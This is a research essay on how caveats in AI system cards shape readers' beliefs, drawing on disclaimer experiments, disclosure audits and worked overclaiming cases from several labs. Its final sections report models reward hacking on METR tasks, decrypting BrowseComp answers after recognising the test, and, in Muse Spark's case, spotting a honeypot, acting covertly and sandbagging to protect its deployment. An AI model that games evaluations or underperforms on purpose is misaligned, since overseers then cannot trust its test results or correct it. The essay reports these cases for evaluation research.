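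Bott and colleagues also tested a meaningless caveat, in which they introduced an irrelevant fact about activity in a brain region as "one caveat to the findings". Perceived confidence still fell by 6.3 points (P = 0.033), but the same fact had no such effect when they introduced it as an exciting development. They conclude that writers should include a caveat even if many readers will not understand it. The result also implies that an empty caveat can make a report seem careful.

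Another limit, which Bott and colleagues acknowledge in part, is that these experiments measured how confident the researchers seemed to readers but did not test what readers would do. A reader can notice that researchers are being cautious and still believe the finding. Each reader also saw stories with and without caveats, which may have made the caveats more noticeable than they would be in a single document.

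Many people will learn about a system card from the news, so a caveat will reach them only if news stories repeat it. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of 312 press releases from nine British press offices. For about half the releases, the researchers proposed adding a statement on whether the study could show cause and effect, unless the release already had one. The offices rejected 45 of the 111 proposed statements. Such a statement appeared in 15% of news stories from these releases, compared with 10% of stories from the other releases (95% interval for the odds ratio 0.9 to 2.6).

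That comparison is weak because many releases did not contain the content their group called for. When Adams and colleagues instead sorted the releases by what they actually contained, the statement appeared in 20% of stories from releases that included it and in no stories from the other releases. This second comparison is not randomised, but it shows that most stories left the statement out even when the press release included it.

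Journalists covered 53% of the releases assigned a statement and 56% of the rest, so they did not clearly avoid the cautious releases. In a mock newsroom, Bott and colleagues likewise found that caveats did not affect which press releases 29 journalism students chose. Caveats may discourage sharing on social media, however, because users share posts about scientific findings less often when the posts express more uncertainty.

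Developers may also worry that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website. Numerical ranges reduced trust only slightly, while verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it more. Readers' prior beliefs about contested topics such as immigration affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

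In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) gave 10,519 people COVID-19 statistics with or without a numerical range. The range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source. This is reassuring for sampling error, which evaluators can express as a range. But they usually have to describe weak elicitation or evaluation awareness in words, which may lower trust more.

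### Compulsory disclaimers

American food labels offer a closer parallel to formal non-claims. In 1999 a court criticised the FDA for restricting weakly supported health claims without considering whether a disclaimer could prevent them from misleading people. Two FDA researchers then tested several disclaimers on 1,920 shoppers in five malls (Derby and Levy, 2005, *Effects of Strength of Science Disclaimers on the Communication Impacts*). Each shopper saw two randomly assigned labels, one with a disclaimer and one without, and rated how certain the science behind the claim was.

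Some disclaimers described the evidence in words, from "promising but not conclusive" down to "very limited and preliminary". Shoppers rated the science as about equally certain at every level. The trend across levels was 0.05 standard deviations when the disclaimer followed the claim and −0.02 when it came first, with 95% intervals of about 0.2 either side. Other disclaimers gave the evidence a school grade of B, C or D. Shoppers understood the order of the grades, with trends of 0.24 when the label explained the grade in text (about 0.03 to 0.45) and 0.33 when it used a graphic (about 0.12 to 0.54).

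But the grades also backfired. Shoppers who saw a B for the claim that omega-3 protects the heart, or a C for the claim that selenium prevents cancer, considered the science more certain than those who saw the claim with no disclaimer. They may not have known that a claim without a disclaimer was supposed to have the strongest evidence, in which case a B would have looked like a good grade. Derby and Levy suggest that shoppers treat the whole label as marketing, and that a mild disclaimer makes the manufacturer seem balanced. Shoppers who first read a one-page summary describing major weaknesses in the evidence still rated the science as no less certain than shoppers who saw only the unqualified claim did.

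FDA's *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims* followed up on these results with separate questions about the evidence and the product. The FDA compared disclaimers in words with grades introduced by a phrase that attributed them to the agency. The table shows how adding each disclaimer to a claim on a food changed the average rating. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference (P < 0.05).

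| Intended strength of evidence | Rating of the evidence: words | Rating of the evidence: grade | Expected health benefit: words | Expected health benefit: grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −0.83* | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.92* |
| C | −1.35* | −1.22* | −0.14 | 0.54* |
| D, first claim | −1.60* | −2.22* | −0.89* | −0.29 |
| D, second claim | −2.59* | −2.58* | −0.98* | −0.47* |

This time, worded disclaimers did lower ratings of the evidence for foods, though their effects for dietary supplements were inconsistent. More importantly, people who rated the evidence as weaker did not always expect less benefit. At level C, the worded disclaimer lowered the evidence rating by 1.35 points on a five-point scale but hardly changed how much benefit people expected from the food. With a grade of C, people rated the evidence as weaker but expected more benefit. Only the most negative wording, at level D, clearly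 reduced both ratings, and that comparison is imperfect because the level D claims were about cancer while the others were about heart disease.

People can therefore accept that the evidence for a claim is weak and still believe the claim. Readers of a system card might agree that a test was limited without changing their opinion of the model.

The disclaimer on American dietary supplements is even closer to a non-claim, because it names the conclusions it denies. It states that the FDA has not evaluated the manufacturer's statement and that the product is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease. In 2015 Aaron Kesselheim and others reviewed the research on it in *Health Affairs* and reported in their title that these disclaimers "do not reliably communicate the intended issues". Naming the unsupported conclusion is apparently not enough to communicate a caveat reliably.

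### Effects on the person who discloses

Writing a non-claim could also change how the writer behaves. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) studied a related kind of statement, the disclosure of a conflict of interest. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was high suggested about $20, or about $24 if they had to disclose this incentive. Participants did not discount the advice enough to make up for the extra exaggeration.

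There are two likely explanations. An adviser who has given a warning may feel free to exaggerate, which psychologists call moral licensing. Or the adviser may inflate the advice because they expect the listener to discount it.

Later results are mixed. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found the effect again in 2011 with estimates of house prices. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters did not find it in their 2013 experiment, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*. In 2014 Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it avoided it more often.

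The comparison with non-claims is loose, because these advisers disclosed a motive rather than a gap in the evidence. Still, a developer who has listed what a test does not show might feel freer to write a confident headline. More hopefully, the 2014 result suggests that a developer may run a missing test if they would otherwise have to admit to skipping it.

### Wording, placement and expert readers

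Readers' beliefs changed most clearly when researchers rewrote the headline or the conclusion. A developer could therefore put a non-claim in the sentence that states the safety conclusion, instead of in a later section on limitations. The evidence for this placement is indirect, since the rewritten texts differed from the originals in several ways. Derby and Levy varied the position of disclaimers directly, and their worded disclaimers failed in either position.

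Specific wording seems better than general wording. The FDA's results also suggest describing both the quality of the evidence and what its gaps mean for the product. "These tests do not show that the model will refuse a user who rephrases a request" is therefore more promising than "the evidence is limited". If a report grades its evidence, readers need to see the whole scale and know which grade an unqualified claim would receive.

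The results apply less well to regulators than to journalists, business customers and the public. In DOCTOR, the typical doctor spent under three minutes on the abstract, whereas a regulator may spend weeks on a safety case and ask the developer for more data. Regulators with research training may resemble the sceptical doctors whom Tsujimoto and colleagues identified. But those doctors knew the usual weaknesses of clinical trials, while an official who understands sampling error may not know that a better harness can multiply a model's score. A specific non-claim could therefore still tell an expert something new.

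### A trial on system cards

All of these participants judged treatments, foods, coins, houses or science news. A trial on system cards could reuse much of the same design. Researchers would take about 30 short excerpts from real cards, remove the company names, and ask independent specialists whether each safety conclusion goes beyond its evidence. They would choose some excerpts that overclaim and some that do not. Each reader would then receive one excerpt in one of four versions, assigned at random:

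- the developer's conclusion alone
- the conclusion with a general paragraph on limitations
- the conclusion followed immediately by a specific non-claim
- a conclusion rewritten to match the evidence

Experiments would do better to ask readers how likely several specific statements are to be true, such as that the model would refuse the same requests tomorrow, or that a skilled attacker would fail. Asking how confident readers feel would repeat the weakness of the earlier experiments. Readers could also make a decision, such as whether to approve the model for use in their organisation or ask for more tests. A good non-claim would lower readers' belief in the statements the evidence does not support, without lowering their belief in those it does.

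The trial would need to be larger than its predecessors. In SPIIN, removing spin shifted ratings by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Researchers would need about 340 readers for each version, or 1,360 in total, to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of that size. They could find that many journalists, business customers and policy staff, but probably not that many AI regulators. Each regulator would therefore have to read several excerpts in different versions, and might guess the study's purpose. As in uplift studies, the researchers should decide beforehand how large an effect must be to matter.

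A companion experiment could test for moral licensing. Researchers would give the same test results to people who write evaluation reports and ask each of them to write a summary. A random half would list non-claims first. Judges who did not know which writers had listed non-claims would then score the summaries for overclaiming.

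## Audits of what AI model reports disclose

Because a caveat can influence readers only if the report contains it, several teams have used checklists to count how many AI documents contain the details a reader would need. The documents range from short notes posted with a shared model to system cards of more than 200 pages, so comparing scores from different audits is not very informative.

### Early model cards

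The largest survey of this kind, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It analysed 32,111 model cards that were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in October 2022. Software searched each card for keywords that mark the standard sections. It found a section on training in 74.3% of the cards, but a section on limitations in only 17.4% and one on evaluation in 15.4%. Among cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation.

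Including a limitations section did not guarantee useful disclosure. Among those 100 cards, 89% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as that the model is "not intended for production". A disclaimer like this discourages a use without identifying what evidence is missing. The environmental impact sections are an even clearer example of text that takes no effort to write. Only 639 cards had one, and in 542 of those the wording exactly matched a template that model-building software fills in automatically. Liang and colleagues welcomed this because the software tracks emissions, but a keyword search can't distinguish an automatically filled section from one that a developer thought about.

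*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a smaller audit, graded how completely 100 Hugging Face model cards covered 11 categories, using three levels of completeness. Developers usually documented the model's architecture and evaluation metrics in detail. They often mentioned limitations and safety evaluation but rarely described them in depth.

### The STREAM standard

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published a far more demanding checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. The team consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and cited the CONSORT rules for medical trials as a precedent.

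| Group | Criteria | What the report should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to, which scores would show that a capability is present or absent, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, where the answer key came from, and who or what graded the answers, and how reliably |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards switched on, and the methods used to draw out the best performance |
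| Model performance | 3 | Summary scores, their uncertainty, and results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion and its basis, what would have changed it, expected near-term progress, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements |

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 can apply to a single test. For example, either people or software grade the answers, and a report either has a human baseline or explains why it has none.

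A report earns half a point on a criterion if it meets all the minimum requirements, and a full point if it also meets all or most of the further ones. For uncertainty, the minimum is a measure such as a confidence interval. Full credit also requires the report to state how many times the evaluators ran the test and to give the interval in the text, a table or a clearly labelled graph. The half points recognise good-faith efforts, but McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion.

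Only information in the report itself counts. If a benchmark's creators published human scores but the developer leaves them out of the model report, the developer gets no credit for them. But a developer may withhold dangerous details and still earn credit if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's attestation in the report.

Several STREAM criteria concern evidential limits. For full credit on threat relevance, a report must mention any major difference between what the test measures and the real danger. STREAM comes closest to requiring a non-claim in a second criterion from the same group, under which the developer must state whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. For full credit, the developer must also give the score ranges that would count and disclose whether it chose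 them before running the test. In the sample answer, a score below 60%, the level science undergraduates achieve, would be strong evidence against expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score would be only minor evidence of that skill and would call for more testing.

The interpretation group covers how a report moves from results to conclusions. A report must give the developer's conclusion about risk and how it affected decisions, and for full credit must explain how much each test contributed to that conclusion. It must also describe the evidence that could have led to a different conclusion. The sample answer lists five possible findings, any three of which would have raised the risk rating. One is an improvement of at least 30 percentage points in what novices can do. This resembles the decision rule that accredited laboratories must state. The developer must also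 describe notable uncertainties and disagreements about the results, or state that none arose.

### Three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, three of STREAM's creators used it to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). These were among the most detailed reports available at the time. Some other companies had published nothing on their leading models, or too little to grade, so they received no score rather than a low one.

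For most tests, two of the three researchers graded the report independently, but only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three then discussed every grade, settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote, and sent their findings to the companies for comment. The table shows how many criteria each report met at least partly, out of those that applied.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
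|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

The developers left out different things. On a virology test that all three used, only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully satisfied in at least one report, and another eight were partly satisfied at best. Developers could therefore improve their reports a good deal by copying one another.

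No report earned even partial credit on any of the other seven criteria, which included a sample question, an adequate account of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the conclusion. A report that covers most of the minimum for a criterion still gets no credit. For example, Anthropic published a threshold for individual tests but did not explain how several results would combine to raise or lower its assessment of risk. Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of following a fixed rule, but they still want it to register in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk.

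A report has a serious gap if the developer does not state what would have changed its mind, because readers then can't tell whether the tests could have led to a worrying conclusion.

The virology test shows how an omission can mislead. OpenAI's report gives o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, which suggests that the newer model was no more capable. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, ran a harder version in which the model must find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version may have reached its ceiling. In fairness to OpenAI, SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out.

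Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. They point out that this comparison is uneven, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

All three reports predate STREAM, so their scores don't show that developers ignored it. The audit also leaves out red-teaming and uplift studies, which may be a developer's best evidence. The researchers found that applying the detailed criteria still took some subjective judgement.

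### Benchmarks and their published results

A developer who uses a public benchmark also inherits any gaps in the evidence behind it. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found very few of them rigorous. They screened 2,189 candidate papers with the help of a language model. For each paper that qualified, 29 experts then coded how it defined what it measured, chose its questions, scored the answers and supported its claims.

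Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, and 17.1% drew at least some questions at random from a defined set of tasks. Most (78.2%) defined the property they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, citing "harmlessness" as one example.

A second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, and the average agreement was 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The 16.0% is probably the more reliable of the two figures, because it is easier to judge whether a paper contains a statistical test than whether a definition is contested. The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and developers often rely on private tests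 for dangerous capabilities.

One recommendation resembles a non-claim. Where experts disagree about a term, Bean and colleagues suggest that benchmark authors also state what does not count, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. They consider GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but want more clarity wherever people extend the result to logical reasoning.

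A much larger audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026), examined the scores themselves. Reuel, Chim and colleagues built software that combines results from leaderboards, evaluation tools and community contributions into a database, which held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. The missing settings were usually the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

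In 180 cases, both the developer and an independent party had reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark. The independent reports included an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers' reports included none. But a database of this kind can miss settings that a developer published elsewhere, such as in a long PDF.

That problem is worse for the paper's most striking figure, the median benchmark's score of 10.7% for completeness of documentation, or three of the 28 fields in the checklist. The software takes much of this information from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions, which had matches for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. For the other two-thirds, many fields would be empty whatever the creators had published. The low score therefore doesn't show that the creators failed to document their benchmarks, even if Reuel and colleagues are right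 that such patterns are properties of the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources.

The paper also shows why a second report is valuable. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had used the same model, benchmark and scoring rule, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since the threshold ignores sampling error. Safety benchmarks do better than most in that the developer is rarely the only source of a score.

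When the team interviewed people who use evaluation results, those in policy roles wanted clear takeaways because they had little time to piece together technical details. The software therefore shows them a short summary of each benchmark with a line headed "Main caveat". Such a line could be more useful to these readers than a completeness score, if someone has picked the right caveat.

### Whether longer reports disclose more

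System cards have grown longer. Workroom Productions (2026) counted six pages of assessment in Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5, and more than 200 pages in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. Free Systems' *Model Cards* presents 28 cards from nine companies, dated April 2025 to September 2026, as a set of trading cards. Readers can use them to compare safety evidence and gaps in reporting. It lists the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 16 of the 28 cards, so the set is a better guide to those two companies than to the industry.

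It is harder to tell whether disclosure has improved. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports had become more detailed, but did not measure this. Broader audits are less encouraging. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that companies' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell markedly from the year before, to 40 out of 100. The index also covers topics such as training data and environmental impact, so a company's score could fall even if it described its safety tests more fully. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined how 13 organisations document the effects of their models after release. It describes uneven progress and a shift towards sharing information privately.

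Products built on AI models also have disclosure gaps. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that an index of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools and memory, had no public information for 198 of 1,350 entries. The missing entries were concentrated in safety and in how agents interact with their surroundings. Only four agents had their own system card. Leon Staufer, who led the work, said that many developers concentrate on the underlying model and disclose little about the agent. A customer may therefore learn little about the software built around the model from the model's system card, even if the card is 200 pages long.

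A longer card could even be harder for a reader to use. It may cover more tests with no more detail on each, and STREAM gives the same credit for a limitation wherever it appears in the report. Grading successive cards from the same company with STREAM, test by test, could settle the question. Kaur's count of results with exact numbers of failures and trials would also be worth repeating on newer cards.

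### What a checklist cannot show

A report can get a perfect STREAM score even if the model is unsafe or the tests were poor. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can meet the standard when its evaluations or risk assessments are "highly flawed", as long as readers have enough information to discover this. For example, a developer who stated their sample threshold of 60% in advance would get credit for doing so, even if the model scored 50% only because of a poor harness. The criteria on elicitation should help an expert notice the problem, but it would not lower the report's STREAM score.

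Counting limitations also doesn't show how important each one is. Suppose two developers publish the result described earlier, in which a model gave no harmful answers to 520 harmful requests. One lists five limitations, including that all the prompts were in English, but omits that it collected only one answer per prompt. The other discloses only the single-answer limitation, and concludes only that the model gave no harmful answers in this sample. A checklist that counts limitations would score the first report higher, even though the second discloses the most important limitation and draws a conclusion consistent with it.

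Most of the medical papers that ter Riet and colleagues read acknowledged a limitation, but few tempered their conclusions. An audit that only checked whether papers stated limitations would have made them seem far more careful than they were.

An outsider cannot penalise a developer for omitting a limitation known only to the company. STREAM requires a note on major limitations "where applicable", but McCaslin and colleagues concede that readers will often be unable to tell when a report should have had one. This complicates audits of non-claims, because the most valuable ones may depend on facts that only the developer has.

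In a parallel from forensic science, *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) compared five laboratory reports on STRmix, software for interpreting DNA evidence, line by line with the requirements of a published standard. As its title suggests, a report can comply with the standard and still fall short of what a good audit needs. The researchers had to interpret each requirement before they could apply it. For instance, one report did not explicitly describe how the new version of the software differed from the last but referred to the developer's documentation, and the researchers had to decide how much credit to give that reference.

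An empty entry is also ambiguous, because the developer may never have run the check, or may have run it and judged the details too dangerous or too commercially valuable to publish. STREAM's attestations help with the second case, but readers then depend on the independent body's judgement. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, observes that system cards make companies publicly answerable even when the evidence most critical to a decision is not public. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* raises the problem that the organisations described in these documents also control them.

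Audits also need to account for a document's purpose. A Hugging Face card helps people use a model, a conference paper introduces a benchmark, and a system card supports a decision to release. It would be unfair to mark down a Hugging Face card for not giving a threshold at which its author would have withheld the model, but the same omission is a real fault in a system card.

Some of these problems can only be addressed by an auditor with more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that third parties verify developers' safety claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Such an auditor could find an undisclosed limitation or check that a disclosed one is accurate. But outsiders can already test whether a conclusion goes beyond the published evidence. One researcher could read only the methods and results and write down the strongest conclusion they support, and a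 second could compare it with the developer's. This would measure overclaiming directly, though it would be slower than using a checklist and coders would disagree more often.

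## How overclaims arise in published system cards

Evaluators test some version of a model, score the answers and decide what the score means. Others condense dozens of such decisions into a summary, the company writes an announcement, and journalists write about the announcement. At any of these steps, a claim can become stronger than its evidence supports, even if every number in the system card is correct. Following particular claims through the documents shows how this happens, which the audits' counts of missing entries do not. Most of the recent cases come from Anthropic, partly because its cards are long enough to contain the details that expose a discrepancy. A shorter card could have the same faults but lack the details needed to detect them.

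### Verdicts without a threshold

In spring 2025, three developers published biology results that were hard to connect to their verdicts. OpenAI's report on o3 described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and therefore still below its "high" threshold. The report gave scores on four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI noted that the first was close to saturation, meaning the model scored near the top of the scale. On the other three, o3 matched or beat human experts. A reader could just as easily conclude from these scores that the model had crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help with the hardest stages of making a weapon, but it shared results only from six multiple-choice tests.

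The reasoning about hacking had the same gap. OpenAI argued that its models did not solve enough professional-level hacking puzzles to be dangerous. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what percentage would have counted as dangerous. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, two of which Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten, but did not give the scores.

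Reed and colleagues' audit found that none of the three companies adequately stated which biology results would have changed its conclusion, though all these conclusions may have been right.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 handles the release decision itself better, because it includes the non-claim in the conclusion. The company wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold for stronger safeguards but could not clearly rule it out, so it applied them as a precaution.

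By 2026 some thresholds had become explicit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers one model in two configurations. Fable is the public version, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. The card uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. For the automated tests related to CB-1, the card states which scores count as notable.

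| Test | Notable score | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average, or higher | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | All five criteria met for all 10 pathogens by at least one method | 1 of 10 pathogens |

These lines have little effect on the CB-1 verdict, because Anthropic already treated earlier, weaker models as having CB-1 capabilities. The CB-2 verdict was open. The card's summary of findings bases it on weak novel ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration, and mistakes that only an expert would catch, but does not specify how much improvement on any of these would change the verdict. The expert testers' 0-to-4 scale comes closer to a threshold. A 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's, which is nearly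 the definition of CB-2, and no expert had yet given a model a 4. Anthropic could turn this into a decision rule by stating in advance how many 4s would change the verdict.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same CB-2 verdict, largely by comparing the model with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in that model. Comparison with the previous model is sensible for a single step, but over a long series of modest steps a model could pass the threshold without any one card recording a large change.

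In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. He agreed that the model was below CB-2, but asked what higher number would have crossed the threshold and doubted that the method would catch a sudden change in advance.

The threshold for AI research is easier to dispute because it includes a number. In its 2026 cards, Anthropic assesses whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress, and whether the model is close to replacing its researchers. According to Mowshowitz, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by up to 3. Mowshowitz objected to the verdict that the threshold did not apply to Mythos 5.2. The estimate of 1.9 is just below a doubling, but the range extends well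 above it, so whether the threshold is crossed depends on the decision rule, as with the water sample that measured 9.4 against a limit of 10. Anthropic and METR may also be measuring slightly different things, since faster research does not necessarily speed up progress by the same amount.

METR's contribution to the November card predates this estimate. METR (2026) explains that it made its observations about Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, before finishing the larger assessment, and refers readers to that assessment for its broader understanding. METR had considered full automation of AI research unlikely, but was uncertain.

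A stated threshold does not determine the conclusion if the developer can set the result aside. In September, Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5.1 could run a covert influence campaign. A version of the model without the usual safety training scored within the range associated with the company's second tier of concern about manipulation. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets instead of people. Both are good reasons for doubt, but the choice to use simulated targets came before anyone saw the score, so a low score would have deserved some of the same doubt.

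### Several findings under one label

In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the model "Medium" risk for persuasion. Samadi uses this case to show how a label can hide the results behind it. GPT-4o's text only "marginally" crossed from low risk into medium under thresholds OpenAI had registered in advance, and its voice stayed low risk.

The detailed results were even more mixed. In the text tests, participants read articles or talked with a chatbot about political topics. The AI articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, though they did better in three of twelve comparisons. In the voice tests, AI audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human clips, and AI conversations 65% as much as human ones. Little of the effect remained a week later.

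OpenAI's rating followed a cautious rule in which the worst result sets the label. This is reasonable for release decisions, because a model that is risky in one mode is risky, but it informs readers poorly. Voice attracted the most attention of GPT-4o's features, so a person who saw only the label might have thought the voice was the persuasive part. That mistake exaggerates the danger, though the label could also have reassured readers, since OpenAI's rules at the time allowed the release of a model rated medium.

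Samadi points out that readers will remember and repeat the category more easily than the word "marginally". The line "text: borderline medium; voice: low" would have avoided this problem. OpenAI's later framework tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement rather than persuasion, so the persuasion rating is now of historical interest.

### Scores that measure something else

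METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 produced two very different estimates of the model's time horizon from the same runs. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes this case and recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified and why.

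A headline horizon of 13 hours would have overstated what the model could do without cheating. But 6 hours may be too low, because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on. The correction also has mixed implications for safety, since a shorter horizon suggests a less capable model, but the correction was needed because the model cheats.

Scores on open-web benchmarks can also overstate the ability being tested. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information online. In *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026), Anthropic describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted the benchmark's answers. Those successes are weak evidence of search ability, though they reveal a good deal about the model's other capabilities.

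Other scores understate ability. In a UK AISI test on simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. According to OpenAI, performance was still rising at the largest budget tested. A report could state the score at 100 million tokens accurately and still overclaim by calling it the model's limit. Counting attempts differently can have an even larger effect. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

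Updating a test can also change which model appears more capable. On SecureBio's virology test, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the updated version that Anthropic introduced in September 2026, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic discloses both sets of scores and does not consider the differences meaningful, but a reader who saw only one set might conclude that one model knew more virology.

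The text of a system card can be misleading even when its tables are correct. In the 2025 card, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of harmful requests, compared with 98.96% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and called the new model's rate of harmful responses "slightly higher". That rate was about 50% higher, at 1.57% compared with 1.04%. The card explains that Opus 4 was better at biology, and that its new safeguards blocked all the harmful biology answers, which reduced its overall rate of harmful responses to 1.24%. The card also states that all the models refused more than 98.43% of these requests, but Opus 4's overall rate was exactly 98.43%, and its rate in standard mode, without extended reasoning, was 97.92%.

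### Tests that the model recognises

Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, meaning deliberately perform badly. The researchers indicated to the model that high scores might lead its developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third. The most obvious summary of these results is that GPT-5.5 doesn't sandbag.

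But Apollo also read the model's written reasoning, and in 52% of the samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, against 0% of the comparison samples. OpenAI reports both findings and treats the model's suspicion as a reason not to read too much into the first. The other 48% of samples offer some reassurance, since the model must have answered nearly all of those correctly too, but they are not conclusive because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

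Models that recognise a test do not always behave well. The LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Apollo's evaluation of Meta's Muse Spark, which openly expressed awareness of being tested at the highest rate Apollo had seen. The model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning situations designed to tempt it. It then acted covertly and sandbagged to protect its deployment. Readers therefore cannot tell from an awareness rate alone whether a test made a model look better or worse.

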